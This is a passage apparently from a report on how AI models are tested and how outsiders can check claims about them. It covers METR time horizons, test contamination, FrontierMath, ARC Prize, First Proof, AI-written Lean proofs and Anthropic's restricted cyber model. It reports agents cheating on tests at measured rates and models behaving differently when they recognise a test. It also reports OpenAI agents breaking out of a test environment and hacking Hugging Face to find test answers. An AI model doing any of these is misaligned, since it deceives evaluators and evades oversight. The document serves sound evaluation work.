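| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
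| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck. Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate. The rates also don't show how much cheating inflates scores on other tests, because Gray Swan wrote these scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, and another test might offer fewer opportunities or more tempting ones. A high rate is still a good reason to read more of that model's transcripts before believing its results on other tests.

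Testers can't read every transcript of a large test, so they use software to flag suspicious runs and then check those by hand. The network recommends comparing the software's judgements with human labels on a sample. It also advises testers to run agents in a sealed environment and cut off internet access unless the task needs it. But InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

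Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human readers miss cheats too. Efroni therefore built possible cheats into the tasks of an existing test so that software could reliably detect and count their use, although a model may still find a cheat that nobody planted.

Transcripts may also show evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that writes that a task looks like a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and the network wants testers to report such remarks with the score. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware.

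### Measuring tasks in human working time

A reader can't tell from a score of 80% how hard the questions were. METR, an independent testing organisation, tries to solve this by converting test results into human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that METR estimates the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used until the autumn of 2026. METR first paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, it took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts. It then chose a scaffold for each model and fixed faults on a small set of tasks, and then ran the agent six times on each task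 in a larger set. Software and staff flagged possible cheating, and several people reviewed the flagged runs. The whole process took at least one to two weeks per model.

METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, t. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

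A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

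The choice of tasks therefore matters greatly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that in January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, revised some of the old ones and changed its testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR also compared the old and new software on identical tasks and found that two of five models did significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them.

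METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two either way. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Outsiders have found further problems with the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

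The growth rate is more reliable. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out in the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that might not cancel. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

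Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

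The strongest objection is that real work is messier than the test tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that software can check, and the people whose times served as the human baseline were new to each project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from another index of capability, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's normal day of work.

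### When a test runs out

A test becomes less useful as the best models approach full marks, and testers then call it saturated. Halving a model's errors on a 198-question test, from 4% to 2%, may be a big improvement for customers, but it changes only four answers, so a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it. Cheating can also make a test look saturated too early. Kouremetis notes that when Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of Cybench, Anthropic described the test as saturated without reporting an audit for cheating.

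In early 2026, METR began to run out of tasks hard enough for its test. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

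Harder tests are possible, but timing people on long tasks is expensive. Paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of work.

In November 2026 METR published results on a new set with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would pass 100 hours by about June 2027, and METR would again need longer tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

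The update also included work that software can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but that progress is hard to quantify. Each result depends on experts who read the work and may disagree about it, so an outsider can't replicate it by running the same questions through the API.

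## Keeping test questions from the company being tested

A tester who runs a test through an API sends every question in readable form to the company that made the model, so the test is no longer fully secret after its first use. Even if the answer key stays private, the company could keep the questions, pay specialists to solve them and train its next model on the answers. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the tester can avoid this by running the model on an offline computer.

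### Three ways a model can know a test

Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. This is often an accident, because developers collect text from much of the public web, where somebody may have posted the questions. A developer can also train on the test deliberately. Or a developer can train a model on thousands of similar questions without using the test itself, which makes the model better at that kind of question but not necessarily at anything else.

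New questions help to tell these cases apart. In this invented example, three models all score 80% on a test, for different reasons:

| Questions | Trained on the test | Trained on similar questions | Broadly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New questions in the same format | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| New questions on the same skills in another format | 60% | 60% | 80% |

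The scores can't show whether a company trained on the test deliberately or by accident. An investigator would need the training records, a list of who had opened the questions, or testimony from staff, and outsiders rarely get any of these. An accident is less likely if the questions were never public, but they could still have entered the training data through stored API requests.

An answer's wording can show where it came from. In June 2026, three AI systems proved a new variant of Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands in a test run by First Proof, a project that tries AI systems on unpublished research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the solutions reused even the labels B, T, D and H from Schwartz's published paper, and that two never cited it. The systems had clearly drawn on the paper, but they could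 have downloaded it during the test rather than learned it in training. Schwartz had also written the question so that nobody could simply apply the published theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known results, and the latter can be legitimate research.

### Protections and their gaps

A tester can ask for zero data retention, a promise by the provider not to keep the questions. Ordinary privacy settings are weaker. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team turned off the option that let companies train on its data when trying out its first questions, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Zero retention isn't available for every model, and outsiders can't check that the provider has kept its promise.

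The test's maker can withhold some questions, or their answers, from a company that has seen the rest. If the model does much worse on this part, it may have memorised the other questions. But if this part is small, the test can miss a fairly large difference in scores, and testing a hosted model on it discloses its questions to the company.

Questions written after a model's training data ends can't have been in that data. RealMath, for example, takes its questions from recent research papers. But the tester has to trust the company's stated cut-off date, and a model with web search may find the paper. A new question may also closely resemble an old one.

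A test's makers can publish the questions with an encrypted file of the answers and release the key later. Everyone can then confirm that the makers did not change the answers after seeing the submissions. But people can still solve the questions before then and pass off their work as a model's.

Test makers can also replace each set of questions before it leaks too widely. This is expensive, and a model may score higher on a new set only because the questions are easier.

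In principle, the two sides could run the test in a secure environment that neither controls alone. The company would load its encrypted weights into a sealed part of a chip, the tester would load encrypted questions, and only the tester would receive the answers. Neither side would see what the other loaded. This would need the same kind of hardware attestation that could prove which model answered. Such attestation isn't yet practical at commercial scale.

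### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract with OpenAI required permission to disclose this, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing o3's score in December. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding but did not explain what OpenAI could see.

In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them all, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned held-out set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about these arrangements. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

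In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had earlier reassured readers that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and that there was a held-out set OpenAI had not seen. The held-out set did not exist yet. The economist Paul Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Besiroglu's colleague Elliot Glazer as saying that Epoch AI was "currently developing" it. In the final plan, OpenAI would receive the statements of 50 held-out problems but not their solutions.

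So nobody had checked o3's December score against held-out problems. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the other problems, and the company denied using them to guide o3's development at all. But the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training, so a company could keep to it and still run the problems on several versions of a model and announce the best score.

A set of 50 problems would also have been too small to detect modest score inflation. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions the company has, and 15% of the 50 held-out ones. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that ten-point gap is about 5.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

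Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI offers all buyers paid access to the programs that check solutions on the same non-exclusive terms, according to its *FrontierMath* page.

### The ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes puzzles in which a model has to work out an unfamiliar rule. It divides them according to who may see them, as ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* explains:

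- Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them.
- The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test hosted models. It calls them "semi-private" because it has to send them to the companies.
- Only a few trusted parties can see the private tasks, which decide the foundation's prize competition.

The ARC-AGI-2 test has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, the current version, consists of games, 55 of them in the semi-private set (Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*).

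The foundation tests a hosted model only if the provider agrees to zero data retention. It doesn't give models web search, because a search could leak a task. Each result comes from a single run costing no more than $10,000. The foundation publishes scores for unreleased models within 30 days of their release, and sponsors can't delay this or see the hidden tasks early. If it finds that a company has targeted the hidden tasks, it can remove the score, say so publicly and ban the company from future tests.

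The ARC Prize Foundation admits that some tasks may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also compares models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks over time. If models do better on the public tasks but the gap shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, though the gap will also shrink as models approach full marks on both sets.

Outside developers can ask the ARC Prize Foundation to verify an open-source system, which is allowed to call hosted models. On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than three percentage points. This limit looks too strict. For a system that can solve half of all such tasks, the standard error on 120 tasks is about 4.6 points, so an honest entry could easily fail by chance.

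### First Proof

First Proof avoids the problem of leaks by using each set of questions only once. On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, along with encrypted answers. They had proved each result in about five pages or less but had not published the proofs. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system before the team released the answers on 13 February.

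Three of the questions were less original than the team had hoped. A proof sketch for the first was already on its author's website, and the ninth was a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. The main idea in the best AI answer to the tenth had appeared in an older paper. In the team's own tests, the public models solved only the ninth and tenth.

OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems, together solving about eight of the problems at least partially, while public efforts, including the team's own, solved three. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after experts examined it. Google's system seemed to solve six, although experts disagreed about one, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

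It was hard to know how much of this the models had done alone. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asking, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Google said that people had not intervened. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of a few attempts on some problems. The model was also still in training and solved more problems as the week went on, so the results don't come from one fixed version.

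The organisers did not plan to grade the first batch formally and left it to informal discussion. For the second, they ran every system themselves. They gave each one the ten questions in a single file on a rented cloud machine, allowed it 24 hours without human input, and kept the logs. The systems still sent the questions to hosted models, so companies received them, but the organisers published everything about ten days later. Before the test, the people who wrote the questions had tried them on several models under zero-retention terms. They dropped two candidate questions whose answers followed quickly from existing work.

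Thirty mathematicians graded the second batch without knowing which system had written which proof, and at least two read each proof. A proof with an error could pass only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without a further check. The proofs needed careful grading because wrong ones could look convincing. For one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem.

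| Batch | Who ran the systems | Who judged | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The participants | Experts, informally | OpenAI about 5, Google about 6 |
| June 2026 | First Proof | 30 referees | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5, ProofCouncil 7 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | 30 referees | GPT-6 Astra 7, ProofCouncil 9 |

ProofCouncil, a scaffold that an academic team built mainly around OpenAI's models, cost $1,888 to run in October, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, according to First Proof (2026). Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. That batch introduced negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted only five proofs, three of which were correct.

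By October, AI systems working without human input were solving more research problems than either company had reported solving in February. The comparison doesn't show how much human help contributed to the February results, because both the problems and the models had changed. People still contributed before the test, by designing the scaffold that helped ProofCouncil solve two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

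First Proof also accepts money from AI companies, including unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike Epoch AI in 2024, it disclosed this in the report that presented its results. The mathematicians who contributed problems to the second batch also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Keeping questions secret protects a test from the companies being tested, but it also hides the test's mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test. Outsiders had been able to read only 12 of FrontierMath's problems.

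Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version of the test, though their ranking stayed similar. The old scores had therefore understated what the models could do. The rise is also mild evidence that the models had not memorised the old answer key, because a model that repeated the key's wrong answers would have lost marks when Epoch AI corrected them.

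One remedy is to publish a random sample of the questions for specialists to check. If 42% of a test's questions are faulty, a random sample of 12 will include at least one faulty question more than 99% of the time. But finding no errors in the 12 would rule out only error rates above about 22%. The check also works only if someone other than the test's makers chooses the sample.

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its testing code, its settings, and models' answers to the public tasks. Three outside academics review its methods. Outsiders can therefore check the procedure, but they have to trust the foundation about the hidden tasks, and the academics don't review every result.

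First Proof publishes the problems, proofs, referees' reports and logs after each batch ends. Outsiders can then check everything, but later models have to be tested on different problems. Each batch has only ten problems, which makes progress hard to tell from luck. A system that can solve 80% of such problems would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time, and nine or ten right slightly more often.

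Some tests don't need a secret answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The questions can be public because there are no known answers to leak. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AIs solved none, so the test can't yet rank most models. An overlooked solution may also turn up in an old paper, and each problem that somebody solves becomes less useful for testing later models.

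## Checking claims about models the public cannot use

Once OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI could run FrontierMath on it and find that customers were not getting the system behind the December score. Outsiders can't do this with a model that stays inside the company or goes only to chosen customers. They have three other ways to check a claim about it:

- They can check what the model produced, such as a proof or a program. This may settle whether the output is correct, but not how many attempts it took or how much people helped.
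- They can rely on testers whom the company has let in. Those testers may have had a different version of the model, or a reason to be kind to the company.
- They can ask somebody with access to run their questions. They then have to trust that the answers came from the right model, without help or selection.

### Two proofs that anyone can check

In autumn 2026 AI helped to solve two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof with a model the public could not use. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture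 about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude.

Outsiders can check both proofs without access to either model, because both exist as code in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

A claim that "Lean accepted it" can still go wrong in several ways. The day after Alpöge's release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria:

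1. The theorem has to say what mathematicians mean by it. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines and got the same result.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a different one with the same name. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
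4. The proof has to be valid even if Lean has a bug. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it too. Two of these come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written checker found no errors. He used Anthropic's own Claude Code to run the checks, but this is a small weakness because separate programs did the checking and anyone can repeat it with the published scripts.

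The proof was known to be correct before it was understood. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge had posted only the code and a four-page note. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page explanation, but it relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

People also have to decide whether a correct theorem is the one they wanted, because a proof checker cannot. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's proof covers a fluid with an outside force acting on it, a part of the problem that mathematicians had often ignored. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

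Outsiders can't make these checks until the company publishes the files. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had announced its result on a call with reporters, while the mathematicians it was in dispute with had already published code that a computer could check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) now links to a written proof and the Lean code.

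### Attempts, cost and human help

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts it took, but anyone judging what the model can do next time needs to know that number. OpenAI gave some of this information. Its agents had worked on all six open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and it announced a solution to one of the six. So the system can solve such a problem at least once, but six problems are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

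OpenAI also published its token counts, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, but the estimate fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

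It is harder to measure how much people helped the agents, because the Lean code would be identical whether somebody typed the problem and waited 88 hours or experts kept steering the agents towards promising ideas. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but also as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which could mean either.

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention Claude. That was reasonable, since they were certifying a proof and not a model. The code is 17 million lines long, so software must have written most of it, but that software could have been turning a person's ideas into Lean. Alpöge is a number theorist, so the proof doesn't show how far Claude would have got with a user who isn't one.

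To check a claim about a model the public cannot use, outsiders would need the dated prompts and the full logs. First Proof's organisers get these by running the systems themselves, but a company may not allow this with an unreleased model.

### The dispute over where the idea came from

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year. The two used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and put all their drafts into Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September.

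Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about this work had reached the company. Scientific American reports a more specific allegation that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to the version with an outside force after hearing about the pair's work. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions. In the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says the company replied that the model did not look up user data, and that it did not answer when asked again about training.

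OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and only later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says the two proofs differ significantly. It also says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not most of the project.

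*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence proving that the model had been trained on the pair's private work. Outsiders can't test that allegation without OpenAI's training records. Comparing the proofs would help only if they shared something distinctive, like the labels that some systems copied in First Proof's Möbius problem. Two proofs can look different even if drafts of one helped lead to the other.

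The rumour matters even if the model never trained on the drafts, because someone who knows that a problem has a solution within reach will be more willing to spend millions of dollars on it and less likely to give up. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone else's agents to find it. The result still shows that OpenAI's system could produce a very hard proof, but it is weaker evidence that the system could have picked out a solvable problem without a hint.

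### Claude Mythos Preview and its chosen testers

Unlike a proof, a list of every way to break into a bank's computers isn't safe to publish. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

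Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software first. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

Outsiders could check some of the evidence. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired, one of which was 27 years old. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Changing even one letter of the description would change the code, so anyone can later confirm what Anthropic had in April, as with First Proof's encrypted answers. The hash doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised or whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaw.

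The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

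Later the institute received a newer version of the same model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the new results:

| Model | Finished the 32-step simulation | Finished a second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Never |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

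With only ten attempts, luck would produce a gap of three or more on the first simulation about a quarter of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The newer version's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. The institute warned that its networks had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

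The two versions of Mythos Preview confused the public debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some sceptics had called the model no better than GPT-5.5, and that they were right about the early version. Anthropic's partners had the stronger one. If the model had been public, readers could have compared the two versions themselves, but they had to rely on the testers to report which version they had tested.

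The partners' own reports, several of which Epoch AI collected, were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These firms know their own software well, so they are good judges of whether a flaw is real. But Anthropic chose them and subsidised their use of the model, and none of these reports compares the model with an older one on the same budget.

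The least favorable report came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. Those tools had already been used to check the code, though, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

### A real jump in one skill

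Epoch AI's review separates two skills that Anthropic's claim had combined: finding a flaw, and turning a known flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. For exploits, it merged about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence isn't all independent, since Anthropic had built one of the tests that contributed most to the jump. But the UK institute's simulations were also among those tests, and they support the same conclusion.

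Epoch AI had no test of finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many flaws 21 notable organisations recorded. In May 2026 they recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as the 2025 baseline, a 262% increase. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much and found as many flaws per dollar as before, the count would have risen just as far without better models.

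There is some evidence that older models could have done much of this work. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this evidence is only partial. A better test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same unexamined software and the same budget.

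Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear and probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms can still save engineers a lot of work. To confirm 40 flaws, they have to check 80 of a model's reports if half are real, but only 50 if 80% are real.

### Safety or a shield

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The critic also found it unclear what role people had played in finding the flaws.

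The best argument for this suspicion is about incentives. A company that restricts a model gets publicity at once, while any contrary evidence takes months to arrive and comes mostly from organisations the company picked. In June, the part of Anthropic's April claim about finding flaws still lacked a clear test. Safety rules can also block tests unrelated to the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation therefore declined to run its private puzzles, which are unrelated to hacking.

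The best argument for Anthropic's restriction is that anyone who could test whether the model can break into networks could also use it to break into them, which is the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at developing exploits was a primary reason for the restricted release. Epoch AI found the strongest evidence for that same skill. Anthropic also gave access to a government institute that published the model's failures as well as its successes, and in October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualify.

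A company worried about its model and one boasting about it would both keep it back, so we can't tell the two motives apart from the restriction alone. But a company trying to avoid scrutiny has little reason to admit testers who may publish bad results, to commit itself to findings by publishing hashes, or to widen access later. Anthropic did all three, so it is unlikely that the restriction was mainly a way to avoid scrutiny.

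A company can restrict a model for sincere reasons and still make exaggerated claims that outsiders can't check. Safety was a good reason to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April, but it doesn't explain the lack of a comparison with an older model on an equal budget. Anthropic or any of its partners could have run one without giving anyone else access. The claim about exploits is well supported, but the claim about a leap in finding flaws remains unproved until somebody runs that comparison.

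### Asking an insider to run the questions

Outsiders can also write their own questions and have somebody with access run them, as Marcus and Davis did with GPT-3. This needs very little from the company, which doesn't have to open its systems to anyone. The outsider chooses the tasks, so the company can't pick only the ones its model does well on. But the person with access controls everything that happens between the question and the answer.

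AI companies don't always run the whole test when they use one that outsiders wrote. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 tasks in a security test called CVE-Bench. There may be a good reason, such as faults in the other six. A model that solved 27 of the 34 would score 79%, but its score on all 40 could be anything from 68% to 83%, depending on how many of the other six it solved.

Suppose an outsider wants to test an unreleased model on difficult chemistry calculations. A careful version might go like this:

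1. Write 200 new questions and keep 100 of them back. Agree in writing on the model version, the settings and one attempt per question.
2. Publish a hash of the questions, the answers and the agreement, so that neither side can change them later.
3. Send the first 100 questions without the answers, and set a short deadline. If each takes a specialist an hour and the answers are due in two hours, the company would need 50 specialists to write them by hand.
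4. Ask for every answer, including refusals, with the full logs.
5. Have the insider run the same questions on a public model too, then repeat that run yourself. If the insider reports 70% and you get 50%, something in the insider's procedure is raising the scores.
6. Grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and publish all the results.

This would catch most honest mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a forgotten system prompt. It would not stop an insider who ran the public model fairly and cheated only on the unreleased one, for instance by running each question 50 times and sending the best answer.

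Outsiders can make it less useful for an insider to rerun a model and send only the best answer by choosing questions whose answers the insider can't check. If the question asks for a Lean proof, the insider can rerun the model until the checker accepts one. If it asks for a chemistry calculation whose answer only the outsider knows, the insider can't tell which of, say, 50 answers is right. Sending the most common one would still help, but much less than picking the correct one every time.

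The outsider can use the 100 questions kept back to check the score later. If the company releases the same snapshot, the outsider can run them through the public API and compare the results. If the model stays restricted, a government institute or a partner that already has access could run them instead. The outsider would still be relying on someone else's account of the model, but not on that of the company that made it.

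## Choosing the depth of access, information and time

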